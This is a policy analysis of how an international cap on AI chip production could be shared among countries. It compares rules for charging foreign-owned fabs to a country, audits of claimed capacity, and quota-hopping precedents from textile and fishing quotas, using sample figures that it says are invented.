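Spending can overstate how much production capacity has been built. The department had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.2 billion by April 2026, but nearly $7.9 billion of the amount paid went to Intel on special terms. In August 2025 the department removed Intel's remaining milestones in exchange for shares in the company. It then treated all six Intel projects as complete, because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs. One of them, a fab in Ohio, is due to open in 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication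 Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), so a negotiator who relied on spending would have counted it as finished about five years early.

Signed customers seem to be better evidence. Intel delayed the Ohio fab, which it had planned to open in 2026, citing business needs and market demand. It later warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. TSMC brought production at its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027, which an executive attributed to customers' demand for AI chips. Subsidies and labour also affected the dates. Samsung's Texas fab, originally due in 2024, slipped while the company waited for federal money, and TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it lacked skilled workers. In Europe, Intel abandoned its planned large plants in Germany and Poland, according to Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*.

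But customer orders become a biased test once companies expect a cap. A chip designer won't sign a large contract with Rapidus if it thinks Rapidus will get no quota, and Rapidus would then get no quota because it had no customers. A government could also tell a state-owned company to place orders. Requiring customers to pay non-refundable deposits would expose some of these arrangements, though a determined government could pay the deposits too.

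Installed equipment is harder to fake than a contract, but counting it would reward countries for buying more machines, as a capacity baseline does. Clawback dates have a similar drawback, because if Japan had to finish a fab to keep its claim, it might finish one that the cap would not allow it to fill. Accepting only evidence from before the talks began would probably avoid these problems. An audit could give full credit for machines already installed and working, partial credit for a fab under construction with customers, and none for a site where construction has not started.

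Such an audit would mostly help the incumbents. Suppose it cut SMIC's claim in the sample industry from 240 units to 160 and Rapidus's from 60 to 20, and left the other claims unchanged. Under the proportional rule with a cap of 1,000, SMIC's quota would fall from 120 units to 85 and Rapidus's from 30 to 11. TSMC would receive 46 of the 54 units they lost. This may be fair if the two companies' plans were unrealistic, but latecomers will always have less to show an auditor.

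The Department of Commerce also tried to get companies to report honestly in the first place. Companies had a reason to understate their expected profits, since a less profitable project could justify a larger subsidy, so the department negotiated agreements for 27 of 40 projects that require the company to share profits above a set level with the government. An authority dividing a cap could discourage overstated claims in a similar way by charging a fee for every unit claimed, whether or not the claimant received it. At $500 a chip, and 8,000 chips to a unit, doubling Rapidus's claim would cost it $240 million. Under the proportional rule, Rapidus would gain about 226,000 more chips of quota, worth nearly $1.4 billion a year at the invented rent of $6,000 a chip used earlier. Removing that gain would take a fee of about $2,800 a chip each year, which would weigh heavily on the largest producer,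 TSMC, because it would owe about $32 billion a year on its claim of 1,440 units.

### Counting need as well as output

Governments would base their claims on security of supply as well as on what their fabs make or could make. They would argue that a country that depends on AI chips needs some production of its own in case a war, blockade or export ban cuts off the supply. The concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan makes this argument hard to dismiss. The same argument underlies the American production target of 40 percent of domestic demand and the January 2026 trade deal in which Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States.

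One way to include need is to average two shares:

claim = (1 − w) × share of world output + w × share of world need

Each country's target is a weighted average of its share of output and its share of need, where w is the weight on need. Suppose Taiwan has 80 percent of output and 2 percent of need, while the United States has 7 percent of output and 70 percent of need (invented figures). With no weight on need, the United States gets 7 percent. A weight of one-fifth gives it 19.6 percent, almost exactly the Biden administration's target, and leaves Taiwan with 64.4 percent. A weight of one-half gives the United States 38.5 percent and Taiwan 41 percent. Nobody has an objective way to choose w, yet a small change in it would shift more production than settling most disputes about baselines.

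"Need" is also easy to inflate. If it is measured by how many AI chips a country buys, a country can raise its claim by building data centres, and the largest claim goes to whichever country is developing AI fastest. If it is measured by planned use, it is just another target that countries can inflate.

European plans suggest that need can be much smaller than the production a government asks for. *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) cites Centre for European Policy Studies estimates that each of the EU's AI factories (publicly supported computing centres) needs up to 25,000 advanced chips and each planned "gigafactory" at least 100,000. The plans include 19 AI factories and up to five gigafactories, which would need roughly a million chips in total, spread over several years. DIGITIMES forecasts world output of about 16 million high-end AI chips in 2026,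 and 20 percent of that would be about 3.2 million chips in one year. The comparison leaves out private data centres, which may need many more chips than the public ones, and the gigafactory figure is a minimum. Still, it gives little support for a European claim to a fifth of the world's AI chips.

According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's main supply problems during the pandemic did not involve cutting-edge chips. European companies mostly expected to need chips of 65 to 90 nanometres, which a cap on AI chips would not affect. Governments still often cite the pandemic shortages, when German car production fell to its 1975 level, in support of national production targets.

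A country that needs chips also does not always need its own fab. If Germany worried about losing its supply, the agreement could guarantee it a share of the chips made in other countries or let it keep a monitored reserve. Both would cost far less than a new fab, and neither would require cutting production in Taiwan. But a guarantee would be of little use if Taiwan's fabs stopped working, and a reserve of AI chips loses much of its value within a few years. There is still a case for some production outside Taiwan, but it better supports a modest fixed minimum for a few places than a claim that grows with each country's demand for chips.

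## Which country is charged for a foreign-owned fab

Much of the new production outside Taiwan will still belong to a Taiwanese company. If states hold the quotas, the agreement must specify whether a chip from TSMC's Arizona site counts against the American or the Taiwanese quota. A host-territory rule charges a fab's output to the country where the fab stands. A parent-company rule charges it to the home country of the company that owns the fab. Negotiators could also split the charge between countries in proportion to ownership or to the value each country adds.

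| Fab | Host-territory rule | Parent-company rule | Split by ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | United States | Taiwan | Taiwan 100% |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | Japan | Taiwan | Taiwan 86.5%, Japan 13.5% |
| TSMC, Dresden | Germany | Taiwan | Taiwan 70%, Germany 20%, Netherlands 10% |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | United States | South Korea | South Korea 100% |
| Intel, Leixlip, Ireland | Ireland | United States | United States 100% |

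The ownership shares come from company announcements in 2023 and 2024. TSMC's partners in Kumamoto are Sony with 6 percent, Denso with 5.5 percent and Toyota with 2 percent. In Dresden, they are Bosch, Infineon and the Dutch company NXP, with 10 percent each. Intel sold 49 percent of the venture that owns its newest Irish fab to the investment firm Apollo in 2024. Apollo is also American, so the sale does not affect the charge.

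The second Kumamoto fab is the only joint-venture fab meant to be advanced enough for AI chips. If it made 100 units of AI chips (an invented number), Japan would be charged for all 100 under the host-territory rule, none under the parent-company rule and 13.5 under the split.

If the agreement splits the charge for a fab by ownership, it has to define whose ownership counts. Investors outside Taiwan hold more than 70 percent of TSMC's shares, so a rule based on where shareholders are would charge other countries for most of what TSMC makes in Taiwan. A more sensible rule would count only the companies that directly own the fab and assign each to the country of its headquarters. Even then, a sale of shares in the fab could move quota between countries even if the fab's output stayed the same.

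A fab's owner and operator might also be different companies. In October 2026 TSMC was discussing a role in Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex. Musk had said that his companies would operate it and might sublease part of the site to TSMC. TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC", according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. If Musk's companies owned the plant and TSMC ran it, a parent-company rule could charge either the United States or Taiwan. The rule should probably charge the operator's country, because the operator decides how many wafers to start.

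### The sample industry under both rules

The next table groups the sample industry's invented output by country. Planned output totals 2,000 units, so the last two columns halve it to fit the cap of 1,000. In the example, Intel produces only in the United States.

| Country | Last year, by territory | Last year, by parent | Plans, by territory | Plans, by parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 800 | 860 | 600 | 720 |
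| United States | 70 | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| South Korea | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| China | 80 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The rules differ by the output of the foreign-owned fabs, which was 60 units last year, all from TSMC Arizona. It is planned to reach 150 units as TSMC Arizona grows and Samsung's Texas fab opens. At that output, with 8,000 chips a unit and the invented rent of $6,000 a chip, the choice of rule would be worth $7.2 billion a year to the United States. Charging half of a foreign-owned fab's output to each country would give the United States 125 units and Taiwan 660.

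Real forecasts suggest the same effect, though they cover all advanced chips, not only AI chips. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung 2026) reproduces a forecast by the research firm TrendForce in which the American share of advanced capacity rises from 18 percent in 2021 to 24 percent in 2030. Samsung and TSMC would own half of that capacity, so a parent-company rule would cut the American share to about 12 percent, plus whatever Intel makes in Ireland. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in showing that Taiwan will stay dominant. He also cites a forecast by ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute, that counts only nodes of 6 nanometres and below. It gives the United States 16 percent in 2029 and Ireland 4 percent, four times China's share. Ireland would have none under a parent-company rule, because Intel owns the capacity there.

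How fast the gap grows depends mostly on Arizona. In *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, Chen (2026) reported in July that TSMC would start moving equipment into its second fab there in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. According to Tung, Taiwan's economics ministry expected in January that the United States would have 15 percent of TSMC's capacity by 2030 and 20 percent by 2036. The sample industry's 17 percent is close to these figures. TSMC has a more ambitious target of 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below in Arizona once all six planned fabs there are running. According to udn's *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊 法人看好「技術領先、贏者全拿」優勢*, Wei has said this will be hard to reach because TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan and the American site faces labour shortages and air-pollution rules.

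### Splitting the charge by value added

Splitting the charge for an AI chip by value added would reflect the contributions of several countries, but design accounts for much of the value. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so only about a quarter of its revenue goes to the direct costs of its products. If design counted, the United States would be charged for most of an Nvidia chip made entirely in Taiwan.

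Negotiators could count only the value added in manufacturing and charge each country for its share. Suppose, with invented figures, that the logic chip adds $2,000, packaging $1,000 and memory $3,000. If the logic comes from Arizona, the packaging from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea, the United States is charged for 33 percent of the chip, Taiwan for 17 percent and South Korea for 50 percent. If the price of memory then doubles, the American share falls to 22 percent and the South Korean share rises to 67 percent. Fabs in Arizona could then make 50 percent more chips on the same American quota, even though no production has moved. Shares that change with every supply contract would be hard to plan around, and companies could easily manipulate them through the prices they charge their own subsidiaries.

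### Who can stop a fab, and who can keep it running

The host government can send inspectors into the plant, backed by police. It can order production to stop, cut off the electricity or take over the plant under its own law. The home government can press the parent company to recall engineers, stop sending money and withhold process recipes, the machine settings for the hundreds of steps in making a chip. Countries that make chip tools have a third kind of control, since fabs depend on them for spare parts and service.

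The Netherlands and China used several of these powers in 2025 in a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. In September the Dutch government invoked an emergency law that let it block the company's decisions, and a court suspended the chief executive. China then banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips. Nexperia stopped sending wafers there, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple parts. The Dutch government's power over the head office did not enable it to maintain the supply of chips, and it suspended its order in November.

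The United States could inspect or close TSMC's Arizona plant even if Taiwan objected. American companies also make many of the plant's tools, although the lithography machines come from the Netherlands. But the process recipes come from TSMC's research centres in Taiwan, and the yield would probably fall without the company's engineers. Samsung's Texas fab is in a similar position, because South Korea lists advanced chip processes as national core technology and reviews their export.

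Japan and Germany could likewise halt production at the joint ventures, but the ventures' minority shareholders are car and electronics companies that could not run a 3-nanometre line by themselves. For Intel's fab in Ireland, the home country is the United States, which could use export controls to cut off Intel's process technology. Ireland could close the fab but has no chipmaker that could take it over.

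Enforcing a cap mainly requires stopping output, which the host country can do alone. The home country's powers are better suited to preventing a host from producing more after it has seized a plant or left the agreement.

A country that neither hosts nor owns a fab can sometimes stop production too. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 presume that advanced chips for certain Chinese designers fall under American export controls. According to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, TSMC told its staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. TSMC would have filled many of those orders in Taiwan. If countries were charged for every fab they had power over, there would be some case for charging the United States for nearly every advanced fab outside China.

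### Taiwan's limits on exporting process technology

Taiwan controls TSMC's overseas fabs mainly by reviewing its foreign investments. Officials have described the technical standard as "N-1" or "N-2", meaning a fab abroad must be one or two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan. In November 2024 J.W. Kuo, then economics minister, said the rules did not allow TSMC to make 2-nanometre chips abroad, according to Taipei Times (2024). By January 2025 his ministry had lifted that restriction for the United States, according to Taipei Times (2025).

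In April 2025 Taiwan's parliament passed a stricter version of Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation. Companies must apply for approval before making large investments abroad or investing in particular countries or technologies. When asked whether N-1 would apply to TSMC's American plans, officials cited six grounds for refusing an application, including harm to national security and to economic development, according to 劉 (2025), *產創三讀強化對外審查 經部：台積電先進技術必留台灣*. The largest fine is NT$10 million, a little over $300,000, though the economics ministry can impose it repeatedly. The cabinet was to set the date the new rules took effect. Taiwanese authorities also considered an N-2 limit on TSMC's exports of process technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*.

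Kung Ming-hsin, the present minister, played down any fixed number of generations in February 2026. 廖's *我半導體赴美關鍵技術N-2？* reports him saying that the government wrote the standard for investments in China, and that a gap exists elsewhere without a legal requirement because companies start volume production in Taiwan first. udn's *台積日本廠直攻3奈米 經長：台灣產業不會「空洞化」* reports him adding that, in practice, officials do ask for a lag in other countries. The position in 2026 therefore seems to be a case-by-case review with a customary lag of about one generation. TSMC's plans fit this. It was already making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan when it chose 3 nanometres for Kumamoto, and its third Arizona fab may start 2-nanometre production in 2028, when TSMC expects to begin making its newer A14 generation in Taiwan.

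The review covers only part of TSMC's American investment. CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the ministry approved another $20 billion for a wafer fab and advanced packaging in Arizona, its sixth approval, bringing the total to $44 billion. TSMC's announced American investment had reached $265 billion by October. An official quoted in udn's *台積增資亞利桑那廠200億美元 經長：台灣產能仍第一* said that the review covers the subsidiary's share capital, and that money borrowed abroad may not need approval.

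Taiwan's main opposition party, the Kuomintang, wants tighter limits. Its proposed chip security law would restrict the size of overseas fabs, require parliament's consent and control the departure of key staff, according to NOWnews' *藍營擬推《晶片國安法》 龔明鑫示警：過度管制恐破壞台灣矽盾*. Kung objects that companies might then do their research abroad, where Taiwan could not restrict its use.

If the agreement used a host-territory rule and recalculated shares every few years, each fab that Taiwan approved abroad would later reduce Taiwan's quota. Taiwan would then have a reason to refuse approval, and its investment review would give it a legal way to do so. A parent-company rule would remove that reason.

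### How treaties and customs offices count production

Existing treaties mostly count by territory. Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reports the ozone-depleting chemicals made in its country, whoever owns the factory. American and British CFC makers had plants in several countries, and each plant's output counted toward the country it was in. The treaty also limits consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a chemical made in one country for use in another counts toward the first country's production and the second country's consumption.

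Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments similarly declare the relevant plants on their territory or in other places under their control, and admit inspectors to them. For the most dangerous chemicals, each member may produce or otherwise acquire no more than one tonne a year in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection. The convention also requires governments to prosecute their own citizens for violations committed abroad. A chip agreement could likewise charge a fab's output to the host country and require the home country to punish executives who help an overseas subsidiary cheat.

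The trade deal of January 2026 between the United States and Taiwan is also a precedent for crediting chip production by location, although the benefit goes to the company and the aim is to draw fabs to the United States. A Taiwanese company that builds a fab there may import chips free of tariffs, up to 2.5 times the planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its actual American production afterwards. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* cites an analyst's estimate that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be exempt once 40 percent of its capacity was in the United States. This is consistent with the deal's terms, since 1.5 times 40 percent equals the 60 percent of capacity left elsewhere.

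Customs offices disagree about how to determine a chip's country of origin. On 11 April 2025, as Chinese tariffs on American goods rose to 125 percent, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare the location of the wafer fab as a chip's origin, whether or not the chip was packaged. It cited the customs principle that a product originates where processing changes its four-digit tariff code. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan therefore escaped the tariff, while an Intel chip from an Arizona fab did not, even if Intel had packaged it in Malaysia. European rules of 1989 also based origin on the wafer stage. American customs rulings have often based it on where the chip was assembled into a finished part.

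These rules are weaker precedents than the treaties, because governments wrote them to collect duties and can reinterpret them when a tariff becomes inconvenient. But the fab's ownership doesn't matter under either approach. Customs offices would treat a chip that TSMC makes and packages in Arizona as American.

### A wafer from Arizona, packaged in Taiwan

A host-territory rule must specify which production step counts. In April 2026 TSMC's customers were still sending much of their Arizona output to Taiwan for packaging, according to 정's *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*. If the agreement charged each unit to the country where it was packaged, all 60 of TSMC Arizona's units in the sample industry could count as Taiwanese. Taiwan would then have 860 units and the United States 10, the same as under the parent-company rule.

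That result would not last. TSMC has started building its own packaging plant in Arizona and wants CoWoS there before 2029. Amkor plans to finish a plant in the state by the middle of 2027 and start production in early 2028, according to udn's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. The same report says that chips packaged in Taiwan face an American tariff of at least 15 percent when they return to the United States, which gives TSMC a reason to package them in Arizona. Chen (2026) reported in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that the two companies signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand packaging in Arizona. If the charge depended on where chips were packaged, these plants would shift quota use from Taiwan to the United States without any increase in wafer production. Amkor could also package chips from Taiwanese wafers, and those chips would then use American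 quota.

Charging the country where the wafer fab is located is simpler. Inspectors could count each chip that passes the electrical test against that country's quota before it leaves the site. The packaging plant would check the serial number and report what became of the chip, but nobody would count the chip against a quota again.

### The host's case and the home country's case

A host country can point out that its taxpayers helped pay for the fab. Germany promised up to €5 billion for the Dresden plant, about half its cost. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the CHIPS programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and TSMC's award was $6.6 billion. Under a parent-company rule, the American government could have subsidised a fab whose output Taiwan was entitled to cut. In the sample industry, Taiwan would hold 720 units and could give them all to fabs at home, leaving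 those in Arizona idle.

The American subsidy alone is a fairly weak reason to charge TSMC's Arizona fab to the United States, because it was about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC planned to spend at the time. Jurisdiction is a better reason, because charging the parent company's country would make Taiwan responsible for a factory that its inspectors could enter only with American permission. It would also draw the Arizona fab into the dispute over Taiwan's status. If China succeeded in having TSMC's output counted in the Chinese total, that total would include chips made in the United States.

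Taiwan replies that the fab would be useless without its technology. TSMC developed the processes in Taiwan over decades, trained the engineers and took most of the financial risk. According to TSMC, by April 2026 the first Arizona fab had a yield similar to that of the fabs in Taiwan, which suggests that the company had transferred much of its expertise. A host-territory rule would let the United States gain quota from that work and then favour its own companies. If quotas were based on planned output, the United States would hold 200 units. It could give Intel the 100 and Samsung the 60 that they plan to make, leaving TSMC Arizona with 40, a third of its proportional share.

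The host-territory rule is still the better basis for a cap, mainly because it charges the output to the government that can stop it. Taiwan objects more to how a host would use the quota than to where the output would count. The agreement could meet much of this objection by requiring each government to divide its quota among the fabs on its territory by the same formula, whoever owns them. TSMC Arizona would then get 120 of the 200 American units, Intel 50 and Samsung 30. Taiwan would still have 120 fewer units than under the parent-company rule, and it would probably ask for something in return before approving another fab abroad.

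## Quota hopping: what textile and fishing quotas show

When only some countries have spare quota, companies have a reason to seek it out. Under a host-territory rule, they can move production to a country that has some. Under a parent-company rule, they can sell the factory to an owner from that country. Both are forms of quota hopping. Clothing makers moved factories for decades under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, and in the 1980s Spanish fishing companies registered boats in Britain to catch fish from Britain's quota.

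### How the Multi-Fibre Arrangement worked

From 1974 to 1994 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement let rich countries limit their imports of textiles and clothing from poorer ones. Its text is the *Arrangement Regarding International Trade in Textiles* (1973) of GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each importing country negotiated limits with each exporting country, product by product, and there was no worldwide ceiling.

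If the United States decided that cheap shirts from South Korea were disrupting its market, it would ask South Korea for talks, and the two might sign an agreement with a yearly limit on shirts. If they had not agreed after 60 days, the United States could impose a limit itself, normally no lower than South Korea's shipments over the twelve months ending two months before the request. An exporter that expected a request could therefore raise its limit by shipping more beforehand, though it had to guess the date. The United States had one such agreement in 1962, with Japan, and 40 by 1994, each covering up to 105 categories of goods, according to *The World Bids Farewell to the Multifiber Arrangement* (MacDonald, 2006).

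Limits normally rose by at least 6 percent a year. At that rate, a hypothetical limit of 100,000 dozen shirts would reach about 179,000 dozen after ten years. But many limits grew more slowly. An agreement with Poland, available from the WTO, allowed 6.5 percent for one group of products and only 1 percent for two others. The American quota on cotton trousers from China hardly changed from the early 1980s to 2004, according to MacDonald, while China's textile industry became the largest in the world.

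Exporting countries also had some flexibility within a year:

| Flexibility | What the exporting country could do | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Swing | Exceed the limit on one product and give up the same amount on another | 7 percent of the limit |
| Carryover | Use quota left over from the year before | 10 percent, including any carry forward |
| Carry forward | Borrow from the next year's quota | 5 percent |

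A country with a limit of 106,000 dozen shirts could ship about 124,000 dozen, or 17 percent more, if it used all its swing and carryover. The extra came from its trouser quota (swing) or from shirt quota it had not used the year before (carryover). This let factories recover from a bad season while the country's total across products and years stayed within its limits.

### Factories that followed the quota

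Importing countries were supposed to leave small exporters alone and not penalize new ones for their lack of past exports. A company that had reached the limit in one country could therefore open a factory in another that had no limit yet or could not fill the one it had. Limits on Japan and Hong Kong created openings for Taiwan and South Korea, and later limits on those two created openings for Thailand and Indonesia. *Production shift for the Hong Kong clothing industry* (Au and Yeung, 1999) found that Hong Kong firms had invested abroad to escape such limits since the late 1950s, and that the search for quota or privileged market access determined where they went. Taiwanese firms later opened factories in Lesotho and elsewhere.

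Bangladesh is the best-known host. *Four Decades in the Global Apparel Value Chain* (Fakhruzzaman, 2025) describes how the industry started there. In July 1978 the South Korean company Daewoo, one of the world's largest textile producers, signed a five-year agreement with Desh, a new Bangladeshi firm. Daewoo supplied the machinery, trained 130 Desh employees for seven months at its plant in Pusan, and marketed the clothes abroad. Desh paid Daewoo 3 percent of its sales for the training and 5 percent for the marketing.

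Daewoo owned no part of Desh, so a parent-company rule would have counted the shirts against Bangladesh's quota, just as a host-territory rule would. Yet the machines, skills and customers all came through Daewoo, a Korean company.

Bangladesh had 384 clothing firms in 1984–85. In 1985 the United States began to limit clothing imports from Bangladesh too, but the industry kept growing. At the start of 1998 it had more than 2,600 factories and 1.3 million workers, according to *Export processing zones in historical perspective*, from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO).

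In Mauritius, where Hong Kong firms had begun to invest in the 1970s, the number of women working in the export zone rose from 18,400 in 1983 to 61,000 in 2001. The island's textile and clothing exports grew from $656 million in 1990 to $1.06 billion in 2003, according to *David V. Goliath* (2009), a paper on how Chinese competition affected Mauritius. European tariff preferences also helped, so quotas explain only part of this growth.

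Moving was worthwhile because quota was valuable. Economists estimated from the price of Chinese export licences that the limits had about the same effect on China's exports as an import tariff of 20 to 30 percent. The hypothetical quota rent used earlier for AI chips, $6,000 on a chip that costs $20,000 to make, is 30 percent, at the upper end of that range.

### False labels and the 1996 origin rule

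Some companies used another country's quota without moving their factories. They sent Chinese clothes through a third country and relabelled them there. The Arrangement required governments to cooperate against this practice, which officials called trans-shipment. Under a 1994 agreement with China, the United States could punish repeated violations by deducting up to three times the amount of the mislabelled goods from China's quota.

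Firms could also avoid quotas legally, because American customs officers usually treated a garment as coming from the place where its cloth was cut. A Hong Kong firm could cut cloth at home, have the pieces sewn across the border in Guangdong, where wages were much lower, and ship the shirts on Hong Kong's quota. In July 1996 the United States changed the rule for most garments to the place of assembly, so the same shirts now needed Chinese quota. AI chips would similarly move from one country's quota to another's if negotiators first counted them where the wafer is made and later switched to where they are packaged.

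### What happened when the quotas ended

Governments phased out the textile limits over ten years, starting in January 1995, under an agreement described in the International Trade Administration's *WTO Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* (2022). Importing countries could keep limits on the most sensitive products, about half of the trade, until the last day.

Trade shifted quickly once the textile quotas ended. In the first nine months of 2005, American imports of cotton trousers from China rose to almost twelve times their previous level, and those from Bangladesh and India doubled. Imports from Guatemala fell by 17 percent and those from Hong Kong by 3 percent. The United States and the European Union then negotiated new temporary limits with China.

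Bangladesh became the second-largest clothing exporter, although many economists had expected it to lose its industry. Its exports grew from $0.17 billion in 1985 to over $39 billion in 2019. Fakhruzzaman attributes this to cheap labour, government policy and earlier help from quotas and foreign investors.

Mauritius fared worse. Its export zone lost more than 25,000 jobs between 2001 and 2005, as 112 factories closed. Its textile and clothing exports fell to $819 million in 2005, then recovered to $975 million in 2007 as companies sold more in Europe. *David V. Goliath* mainly blames an American rule about where the cloth had to come from, which kept Mauritian clothes from entering duty-free. Wages probably mattered too, since an hour of labour in the clothing industry cost $1.25 in Mauritius in 2002 and $0.39 in Bangladesh.

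After the cap ended, a fab built only to use a country's quota would be less likely to close than a Mauritian sewing plant. Most of a fab's cost is in its building and machines, which the owner would already have paid for, so it would usually make sense to keep running it. Quota hopping could therefore leave the world with more chipmaking capacity than it would otherwise have.

### Spanish boats under the British flag

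The European Community divides its catch limits among countries, and each boat uses the quota of the country whose flag it flies. Spanish fishing companies had little quota for the waters around Britain, so they acquired British boats.

The resulting court case, the European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame Ltd* (1991), concerned 95 boats. Companies had moved 53 from the Spanish register to the British one from 1980 onwards. The other 42 had always been British, but the companies had bought them, mostly since 1983. The companies were British in law, although most of their directors and shareholders were Spanish.

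Parliament tried to stop this with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which created a new register. A company could register a fishing boat only if British citizens living in Britain held at least 75 percent of its shares and made up at least 75 percent of its directors. The boat also had to be managed from Britain. None of the 95 boats met all the conditions, so from 1 April 1989 they would lose the right to fish.

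The companies sued and won on the main point. On 25 July 1991 the court ruled that the nationality and residence tests violated the right of Community citizens to set up businesses in one another's countries, and that the existence of national fishing quotas did not justify the tests. Britain could still require that managers run a boat from within the country, which is an easy test to pass, but it could not exclude a British branch merely because it took instructions from a head office in Spain. Britain later paid about £55 million in compensation.

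The court had also accepted in earlier cases that a country could require a "real economic link" between a boat and the people who depend on fishing. From 1999 Britain required larger boats to show such a link, for example by landing half of their quota catch in British ports. This gave British ports some of the benefit, but Spanish owners kept the boats and much of the profit.

Companies can thus get around quotas based on territory by relocating, and quotas based on nationality through changes of ownership. The fishing case is weaker evidence for chips, however, because it depended on a right that Community citizens had under their own treaty. Governments can usually block a foreign purchase of a chip company. In November 2022, for instance, Germany stopped the sale of a chip fab to a Swedish company with a Chinese owner, and Britain ordered the Chinese-owned Nexperia to sell most of its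 fab in Wales. A chip agreement could also include an ownership test from the start, so that companies would have no earlier promise to rely on.

### How quickly chip production could move

Daewoo needed seven months to train the staff for a clothing factory, while TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona fab, in May 2020, to volume production there in late 2024. A new leading-edge fab also needs ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so governments would know about it years in advance, and under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could block the sale of those machines.

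Relocation between member countries would also do less damage to a cap on chip production than relocation did to the clothing limits. A shirt maker that moved from South Korea to a country with no limit added to the rich countries' imports. The members' chip quotas would add up to the cap, so if TSMC moved production from Taiwan to Arizona, it would use American quota and total output would stay within the cap. Output would still rise if the United States would otherwise have left some of its quota unused. It could exceed the cap if production moved to a country outside the agreement, where no limit would apply.

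Companies would have several faster options than building a fab. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Time | Rule that it gets around |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a stake in a fab | Weeks to a year | Parent-company rule, or a split by ownership |
| Moving an order to an existing fab with the same process | Several months | Host-territory rule |
| Moving installed tools to an existing building | About a year | Host-territory rule |
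| Licensing a process to another company | About two years | Parent-company rule, and the host-territory rule if the other company's fab is abroad |
| Moving packaging or memory stacking | Months in an existing plant; two to four years in a new one | Any rule that counts chips or memory where those steps take place |

Buying a stake is fastest because nothing has to move. The earlier example assumed that the second Kumamoto fab made 100 units of AI chips, with 13.5 charged to Japan under a split by ownership. If the Japanese partners raised their stake to 50 percent, another 36.5 units would be charged to Japan's quota instead of Taiwan's. At the invented rent of $6,000 a chip, the rent on those units would be about $1.75 billion a year.

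Moving orders would be the easiest route for TSMC. Once it runs the same process in Taiwan and Arizona, moving a customer's chip would require a set of masks at the new site and a period of testing. Moving tools is harder because an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in dozens of containers, and TSMC would need ASML's engineers to install it. Older lithography machines, like those SMIC uses for its AI chips, are easier to move.

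Licensing most resembles Daewoo's agreement with Desh. In April 2014 Samsung agreed to license its 14-nanometre process to GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry, which by 2016 was using it to make graphics chips for AMD in New York State. Under a parent-company rule, Samsung could use such a licence to earn money from chips counted against another country's quota. Few companies could take a licence for a leading-edge process today, because the recipient needs suitable machines and engineers. Rapidus is one of the few, since it based its 2-nanometre process on IBM technology.

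Packaging plants cost less than fabs. In April 2024 SK Hynix announced a $3.87 billion plant in Indiana to package HBM from 2028, while its memory wafers would still come from South Korea. If an agreement assigned memory to the country where it was stacked, Korean memory stacked in Indiana would count as American output.

### Safeguards and what they cost

If inspectors counted each chip at the wafer fab, moving the packaging elsewhere would not affect the quota, and the inspectors would have little extra work. They would need to count HBM separately at the memory fab.

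The agreement should also set a limit for every member, including those that make no AI chips yet, so that a company could not move production to a member without one. For members that make no chips, the limit could be zero until they received a share. Members would have to deny chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, so ASML and other toolmakers would lose sales. Countries with no chip industry might also object to promising never to start one without permission.

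To control moves of equipment, inspectors could keep a register of lithography machines and require approval before any of them crossed a border, even within one company. Approval would take time. Suppose TSMC wanted to move machines for a line that makes 60 units of AI chips a year and had the quota to run it in the new country. A one-month delay would prevent it from making 40,000 chips, worth $240 million in rent at the invented figure of $6,000 per chip. The authority could reduce delays by exempting repairs and replacements, though it would have to check that the replaced machines were no longer in use.

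Moving orders between existing fabs is hard to prohibit and probably not worth prohibiting. The host country's quota already limits how much production can move. But the authority should not raise a country's quota merely because production has moved there, or companies and governments would race to move it before each review. This rule disadvantages countries that want to build an industry. The United States, for example, could attract more fabs to Arizona without gaining the right to make more AI chips.

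Regulators could mostly ignore ownership under a host-territory rule, although a sale could still change who earned the quota rent. If an American company bought Rapidus to use its Japanese quota, Japan would be in much the same position as Britain was when Spanish-owned boats fished British quota. Japan could block the purchase, or allow it on condition that the buyer packaged some of the chips in Japan or sold a share of them there. Either choice would make Rapidus less valuable to investors, which could make it harder for the company to raise the large sums it needs.

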